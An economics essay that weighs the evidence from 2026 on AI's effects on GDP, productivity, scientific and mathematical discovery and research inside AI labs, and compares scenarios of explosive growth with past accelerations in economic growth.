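In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four economists on the staff of the U.S. Federal Reserve find that investment in data centres has risen sharply, both in the buildings and in the chips inside them (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Most of their analysis was done by June 2026. Consumers and firms are taking up AI quickly, but most firms still use it lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs look small and mixed, and the effect on total productivity looks small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the economists attribute this mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread.

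They think large and lasting productivity gains are likely in the long run because AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving.

Fast adoption at low intensity fits all three accounts. The price data are more informative about the extreme scenario, which requires, by 2030, a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has driven up the price of memory chips and other inputs. Together with higher software prices, this has raised headline inflation. The same spending now buys less computing, so supply is already limiting the investment boom to some extent. New chip factories could relieve the shortage, though perhaps not by 2030.

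### How data centres raise GDP

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis release *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth the economy would have if one quarter's pace lasted a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. Faster growth in investment was a main reason for the pickup. Quarterly growth is erratic. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

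Building a data centre raises GDP as soon as construction starts, whether or not the centre turns out to be useful. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on imported chips and $4 billion on American building work and equipment. The national accounts add $10 billion of investment and subtract $6 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion before the computers have run any AI. If the company's suppliers hire workers who produce as much per hour as the average American worker, output and hours rise in proportion, so output per hour stays the same.

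Once the data centre opens, its computers can raise output per hour by giving workers more equipment. If capital's share of income is one third, 3% more capital per hour adds about 1% to output per hour, even without new ideas. The quarterly productivity figures measure output per hour, so they can rise during an investment boom even if A does not.

### The productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the highest rate since 2020. Hours worked did not change, so new construction jobs can't fully explain the rise in output. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew by 2.4%.

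| Period | Growth of output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Growth has therefore recovered from a weak decade to about its long-run average. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, three years into the current period. Manufacturing has not shared in the recovery. Its productivity has grown by just 0.3% a year since the end of 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

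The gain implied by Korinek and colleagues' formula is smaller than the usual revisions to productivity growth. A month earlier, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* had given 2.1% for the same year, 0.3 points lower. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, links the change to the higher estimate of GDP. Estimates of hours worked also change. Early in 2026 BLS cut its estimates for 2024 and 2025, which helped to raise its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. It also put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2% then, but it must have since revised that figure down, because the highest rate since 2020 is now 4.9%.

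An effect of 0.1 points a year would be too small to detect in such data, so they can't be used to distinguish a modest effect from the early stage of a large one. They are evidence against accounts in which the whole economy would already be accelerating, such as Jones and Tonetti's simulation in which every machine improves as fast as computers do.

Labour's share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Korinek and colleagues' model, labour's share falls as AI replaces workers. But capital's share was rising long before generative AI, so the recent drop could simply continue an older trend.

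### Solved problems and submitted papers

Mathematics has changed far more than the economy. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

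OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these results were full solutions and only 21% were counterexamples. They estimate the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result was about eleven times as high, which is still a small part of a mathematician's annual salary.

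These counts show that AI can produce new ideas, but they don't measure A, which rises only when ideas make people and machines more productive. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He expects practical uses to follow once people or AI systems have understood and built on the new ideas. Any resulting increase in A would come years after the proofs.

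Converting a count into a growth rate would also require weighting the results by importance, since one may matter a thousand times as much as another. The famous problems had accumulated over decades, and a solver with new abilities can quickly solve those within its reach even if the rest are much harder. A burst of solutions is therefore weak evidence about β. A better guide would be how the yield changes as AI companies spend more on the remaining problems.

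Under the weak-link formula, a breakthrough in one field might add little. Suppose mathematics made up 2% of research costs and became infinitely productive, and the elasticity of substitution between it and other research were 0.5. Total research effort would rise by about 2%. With λ = 1 and β = 3, A would eventually be 0.7% higher.

Paper counts are an even worse measure of A, because if AI halves the time it takes to write a paper, the number of papers can double without any increase in ideas. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years before. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a limit of two papers a month per submitter, described a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope".

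The mathematical results weigh against any version of the modest-effect account that depends on AI being unable to do difficult original research. They don't refute Acemoglu's estimate, which was about the share of ordinary work that AI could do profitably. They also don't favour the hyperbolic account over the weak-links account, because both predict very fast progress in a field where a computer can do every step and check the answer.

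### Where discovery has sped up

Comparing several fields is more useful than looking only at the one with the most striking results. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes in trend across security flaws, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected the data, and according to the page, mistakes probably remain.

The discovery of security flaws has accelerated most. Researchers disclosed 36 flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in less than half of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025. In OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from six to 39 by early August. But the number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly. According to the security firm VulnCheck, recorded flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers can start exploiting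 a flaw months or years after its discovery, so the gap may narrow.

Of the three, algorithms are the closest to A in models of software progress. Seven public records of algorithmic progress show no clear acceleration. Stockfish, the chess program that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. Its developers have credited a language model with only one accepted change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the total gain. Progress there has been steadier since September 2025. Some entrants may have used AI without reporting it.

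This pattern does not fit easily with a simple hyperbolic account, in which AI would help improve algorithms faster early on. *How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests several possible explanations. People may have spent far more on finding security flaws, AI may be worse at optimisation, or companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. If secrecy is the reason, public records would miss the most important acceleration.

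In the wider sciences, the evidence is mainly self-reported. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and academic researchers, surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half use AI every day, and the scientists report saving almost seven hours a week, which they mostly spend on more research. For someone with a 40-hour week, doing the same work in 33 hours amounts to 21% more research effort. If every researcher gained this much, A would eventually be 6% or 7% higher with λ = 1 and β = 3.

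That probably overstates the gain. Scientists also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for checking AI's output. If laboratories can't run more experiments, time saved on analysis and writing will mostly add to the backlog. These reports are direct evidence of weak links within research, and neither of the other accounts predicts them so specifically. A hyperbolic account could still fit them if machines soon learned to run the experiments too.

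### Measurements inside AI companies

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

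A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug newer AI systems, not that AI does this alone.

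Both statements can be true, because steady progress requires growing research effort. Suppose a company needs to triple its effective research effort every year to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. If each year it doubles its other inputs and AI makes them 50% more productive, effort triples and progress stays on trend. Without AI, effort would only double, and efficiency growth would eventually slow to a doubling each year. In this example, AI is a major factor in progress but doesn't speed it up beyond the existing trend.

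A steady index is therefore evidence against a strong feedback loop in October 2026, but not against a growing contribution from AI. It best fits the weak-link account, since machines write most of the code but people still steer most of the work. Software research is far from the full automation it would need to meet Davidson and colleagues' condition on its own. The rate of change in that 88% figure would be more informative than its current level.

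Measurements from other laboratories don't yet settle the question. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the published report to avoid helping competitors. Publishing it in full might not have produced agreement, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

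OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks how much the company's staff use AI agents, how researchers spend their time, how many lines of code they change, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on a capability index. Most of these measure activity rather than results. Researchers can change more lines of code without making more progress, just as they can post more papers on arXiv, and they can run more experiments while learning less from each one. Only the capability index comes close to measuring results, and it also rises when a company buys more chips.

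Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data and different uses of computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With these figures, outsiders could check whether efficiency was growing faster than increases in staff and computing could explain. A gap that widened each year would support the hyperbolic account, and it could appear well before any change in GDP.

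## How AI growth scenarios compare with past accelerations

The AI scenarios differ enormously in how much they would raise growth above its normal pace. The first three rates in the table are for the United States, which would grow by about 2% a year without AI. The last is for the world, which grows by about 3% a year.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple of normal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
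| Economists' median forecast | 2.5% | 28 years | 1.25 |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years | 2–2.5 |
| Extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 15% | 5 years | 7.5 |
| Explosive growth, as Davidson defines it | 30% | 2 years 8 months | 10 |

Growth rose by a larger multiple around the Industrial Revolution than in any of these cases. *Eureka all day long* (2025) puts world growth at 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth. This 28-fold rise took more than two centuries and added less than three percentage points, whereas in the extreme scenario American growth rises by 13 points in three and a half years.

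Davidson dates two earlier tenfold rises in the rate of economic growth. In the series he used, world growth first passed 0.03% in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

| Rise in world growth | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 0.03% to 0.3% | 6,400 years |
| 0.3% to 3% | About 500 years |
| 3% to 30%, if it happened by 2100 | 74 years |
| 3% to 30%, if it happened by 2040 | 14 years |

Davidson uses past accelerations in growth to answer the objection that no country has ever grown at anything like 30% a year. Someone in 1750 who ruled out growth ten times as fast as any on record would have been wrong.

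The pattern doesn't reliably predict dates, though. The second rise took about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had been shorter than the second by the same factor, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s.

The multiple also depends on the starting growth rate, which is very uncertain. If growth began at 0.1% instead of 0.3%, it rose 30-fold to reach 3%, and another 30-fold rise would take it to 90%. In percentage points, the past gain is about 3 either way, so a gain of 27 points, from 3% to 30%, would have no precedent. The multiple is still the more useful measure if growth comes from a feedback loop, because each round of a loop builds on the last. The comparison with the past therefore depends on how strong the case is that such a loop could start again.

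### Davidson's case for another acceleration

Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, and so was labour until the demographic transition, which he dates to about 1880. AI systems that could do any job would make labour accumulable again and restart the feedback loop between labour and output.

On this account, rapid growth would be a return to an older pattern. Davidson gives about a 75% probability to the theory that a growing population explains the steady economic growth since 1900. It also implies that economic growth will slow this century if people keep doing the research, because population growth is slowing. He therefore also considers stagnation highly plausible.

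In 2021 Davidson put the chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at more than a third. Together these give his headline figure of more than 10% for explosive growth by 2100, though in an appendix he puts it at about 30%. The first probability now looks low. His examples of machine learning's economic impact at the time were search, targeted advertising, product recommendations, translation and voice recognition. Nothing since 2021 has tested the second probability, which is about how an economy would respond to AI that can do nearly everything.

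Davidson also took seriously the objection that if explosive growth were near, some part of the economy should already be growing explosively. He cited seven tests that William Nordhaus ran on American data up to 2014. Five gave evidence against an acceleration, and two implied one only around 2100. Davidson concluded that explosive growth before 2040 was less likely, but hardly changed his view of the period after 2050. AI chips may now be such a sector, since their supply has been more than doubling every year. But the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year for four decades without raising overall growth, so one fast-growing sector is weak evidence that the whole economy will accelerate.

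Davidson has a separate argument, which he calls the "ignorance story", for people who distrust all growth models. If we don't know why growth rose in the past, we can't be confident that it won't rise again, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule it out. The argument works even if growth rose in sudden jumps, because anyone who accepts those jumps has to explain why there will never be another. Being unable to imagine a cause isn't a good enough reason, since people in 1600 may not have been able to imagine the industrial processes that later raised growth.

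Steady growth is also surprisingly hard to explain. In many models it occurs only if some parameter has exactly the right value, so Davidson is more inclined to think the steady period is temporary.

This is a good reason not to treat 30% growth as impossible, but it doesn't justify expecting such growth by any particular date, and it doesn't rule out a long slowdown either.

### Where the analogy is weak

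The steady period is by far the best-measured part of the record. There are only two or three past accelerations, and Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. When he refitted Roodman's model to data from 1300 onward, it still gave better than even odds of explosive growth by 2100, but it did not when he used only data from 1600 onward.

He also corrected the model to account for the current growth rate. Without that rate, it had predicted growth of about 7% in 2020. The correction moved the median date for the first year of explosive growth from 2043 to 2082. The 80% range became 2035 to 2870, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

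Growth has stopped accelerating before. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE it was slower than in the preceding thousand years, and output rose only 1.7-fold. By Davidson's count, world output has risen 5.4-fold since 1970 without growth accelerating, and in the leading economies the pause goes back to about 1900, with a 10- to 15-fold rise in output. The present pause is shorter than the earlier one, but economies have grown much more during it, so it is unlikely to be a chance interruption. The demographic transition can explain it. If it does, the pause is strong evidence that growth will not accelerate on its own, but little evidence about an economy in which machines replace people.

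AI systems can be copied faster than human populations can grow. Even European settlers with plenty of land only doubled their numbers about once a generation, or a little under 3% a year, so a feedback loop that depended on births could not have run much faster. An AI system takes months to train, but its owner can then run as many copies as the available chips allow, and can choose the best system to copy. The limit is then how quickly people can build the equipment. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build.

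One objection to predictions of explosive growth from AI is that other transformative technologies did not cause it. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy adds that economists don't usually attribute past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) answer the objection about earlier technologies by arguing that labour is unique, because it is essential to production but investment can't increase its supply, which electricity and computers did not change. I find this persuasive for AI that can do nearly all work, but AI that can do only part of it would be much more like the earlier technologies.

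The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) interprets the record differently, citing Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. A few general-purpose technologies have raised that amount, between 1650 and 1700, around 1830 and around 1930. AI would be another such technology, and growth would speed up, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time.

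### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine objections. The first argument is the feedback loop. Even if ideas are getting harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs that people can build raises output by at least 60%. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that such models give explosive growth only because of a finely balanced assumption. That is true of models without new ideas, but in this model, which includes them, the condition holds over a wide range. Land and other fixed inputs would have to earn almost a third of income to prevent acceleration. Trammell and Korinek put the current share at about 5%, though it could rise as those inputs became scarcer.

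In the second argument, cheap AI workers are enough to speed up growth, even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 a year at 2023 prices. At that price, their model gives growth above 30% if people invest at least 20% of output, an ordinary rate. But the estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be ten times too low. An AI worker would then cost $150,000 a year, and people would have to invest everything they produced for growth that fast. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, which would slow growth, while falling chip prices would speed it up.

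The third argument is that a single wave of automation could raise output so much that growth would be explosive while it lasted. Suppose machines take over 90% of tasks and become almost infinitely productive, and people move to the remaining 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it rises 27-fold. The growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. A 100-fold rise averages 30% a year if it takes 18 years, but less than 10% a year if it takes 50.

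Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of the nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Yet they put the odds of such growth at only about even, assuming AI that can do most or all of the economy's tasks. Many small doubts can add up to a large one. If the nine objections were independent and each had a 10% chance of being decisive, the chance that none was decisive would be 39%. They think the objections are correlated, which makes the combined doubt smaller.

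Their review also reflects when it was written. They worried, among other things, that language models invented references, and they had no data on AI doing research. The arithmetic behind their ratings has held up better than the ratings themselves, which are best taken as informed guesses.

### Energy, land and the speed of building

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, compare the world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, with the 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight that reach the Earth. Energy use could therefore grow about 8,600-fold before it matched all of that sunlight. The time this takes is

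k ÷ growth rate of energy use

where k is the natural logarithm of 8,600, or about 9. At 3% a year it takes 300 years, at 15% 60 years, and at 30% only 30.

Waste heat from nuclear fusion or fossil fuels would become a problem sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when it would boil the oceans, but much less heat would do serious damage. At 60 times today's energy use, waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. By the same radiation law, that would warm the planet by about 0.6°C before any climate feedbacks. At 30% annual growth, energy use would reach that level in about 16 years.

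Land allows a similar expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and buildings cover about 1.5% of habitable land, so the built-up area could grow a little under 70-fold. Limits like these cap the size of the economy, and so how long it could grow by 30% a year, but they would not stop such growth from starting. Better efficiency would let the economy grow for longer before reaching them.

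The speed of construction could limit economic growth. World energy use grew by 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, roughly two thirds as fast as output. If that ratio held, economic growth of 30% a year would require energy supply to grow by about 20% a year. The best precedent for rapid growth is China, whose economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018. Erdil and Besiroglu note that its growth reached about 15% in its fastest years, half the explosive rate of 30%. China was mostly building things that other countries had already designed, and it had hundreds of millions of workers to move from farms to factories. Until robots can do most of the building, growth far above China's seems unlikely to last.

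### Regulation and slow adoption

Governments could ban AI from certain jobs, restrict training or limit the use of data. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules would be hard to sustain because the gains from breaking them would be so large. They expect the outcome to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. From the 1780s to the 1840s England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. People smuggled the machines out, and England eventually repealed the bans.

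Davidson adds that a single permissive country would be enough to accelerate world growth. If a country with 1% of world output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would reach 15% after about 19 years. National regulation would therefore mainly delay an acceleration. Only lasting rules in nearly every large economy could cap growth, and those rules would be harder to keep as the gains elsewhere grew.

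Slow adoption also delays growth, and it can lower the peak. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a 10,000-fold rise in output from full automation, which averages 12% a year if spread over 80 years. They think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Over 35 years, growth would average almost exactly 30% a year, so even on their assumptions a slow transition would only just count as explosive. But growth could still pass 30% near the end, because the last tasks to be automated would bring the largest gains.

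### Human services and measured output

People may always want humans to provide some services. Chess programs play better than any human, but spectators still watch human tournaments. The Foundation for American Innovation cites baristas, who earn more than $17 an hour in Washington even though machines can already pour coffee.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would prefer humans to do 5% to 10% of today's tasks. Even if the share were 25% and σ were only a third, automating everything else would raise output eightfold. Growth would average 30% a year only if that happened within eight years. Afterwards, human services would take up most spending, and growth would fall to the rate at which those services improved. This preference would therefore cap long-run growth but allow a large burst first. Tasks that people must supervise because AI is unreliable have the same effect until the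 AI improves.

Davidson doubts the cap would hold, because countries would keep spending on things like military technology, which machines could make. Erdil and Besiroglu add that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

GDP could also fail to record an acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. New and better goods are a bigger problem. Nordhaus's estimates for the period from 1800 to 1992 imply that real wages grew by 1.9% to 2.7% a year, compared with 1.4% in the standard figures. If statisticians missed the same proportion of growth in an AI-driven economy, true growth of 30% could be recorded as about 15% to 22%, which is below Davidson's threshold but would still show an acceleration.
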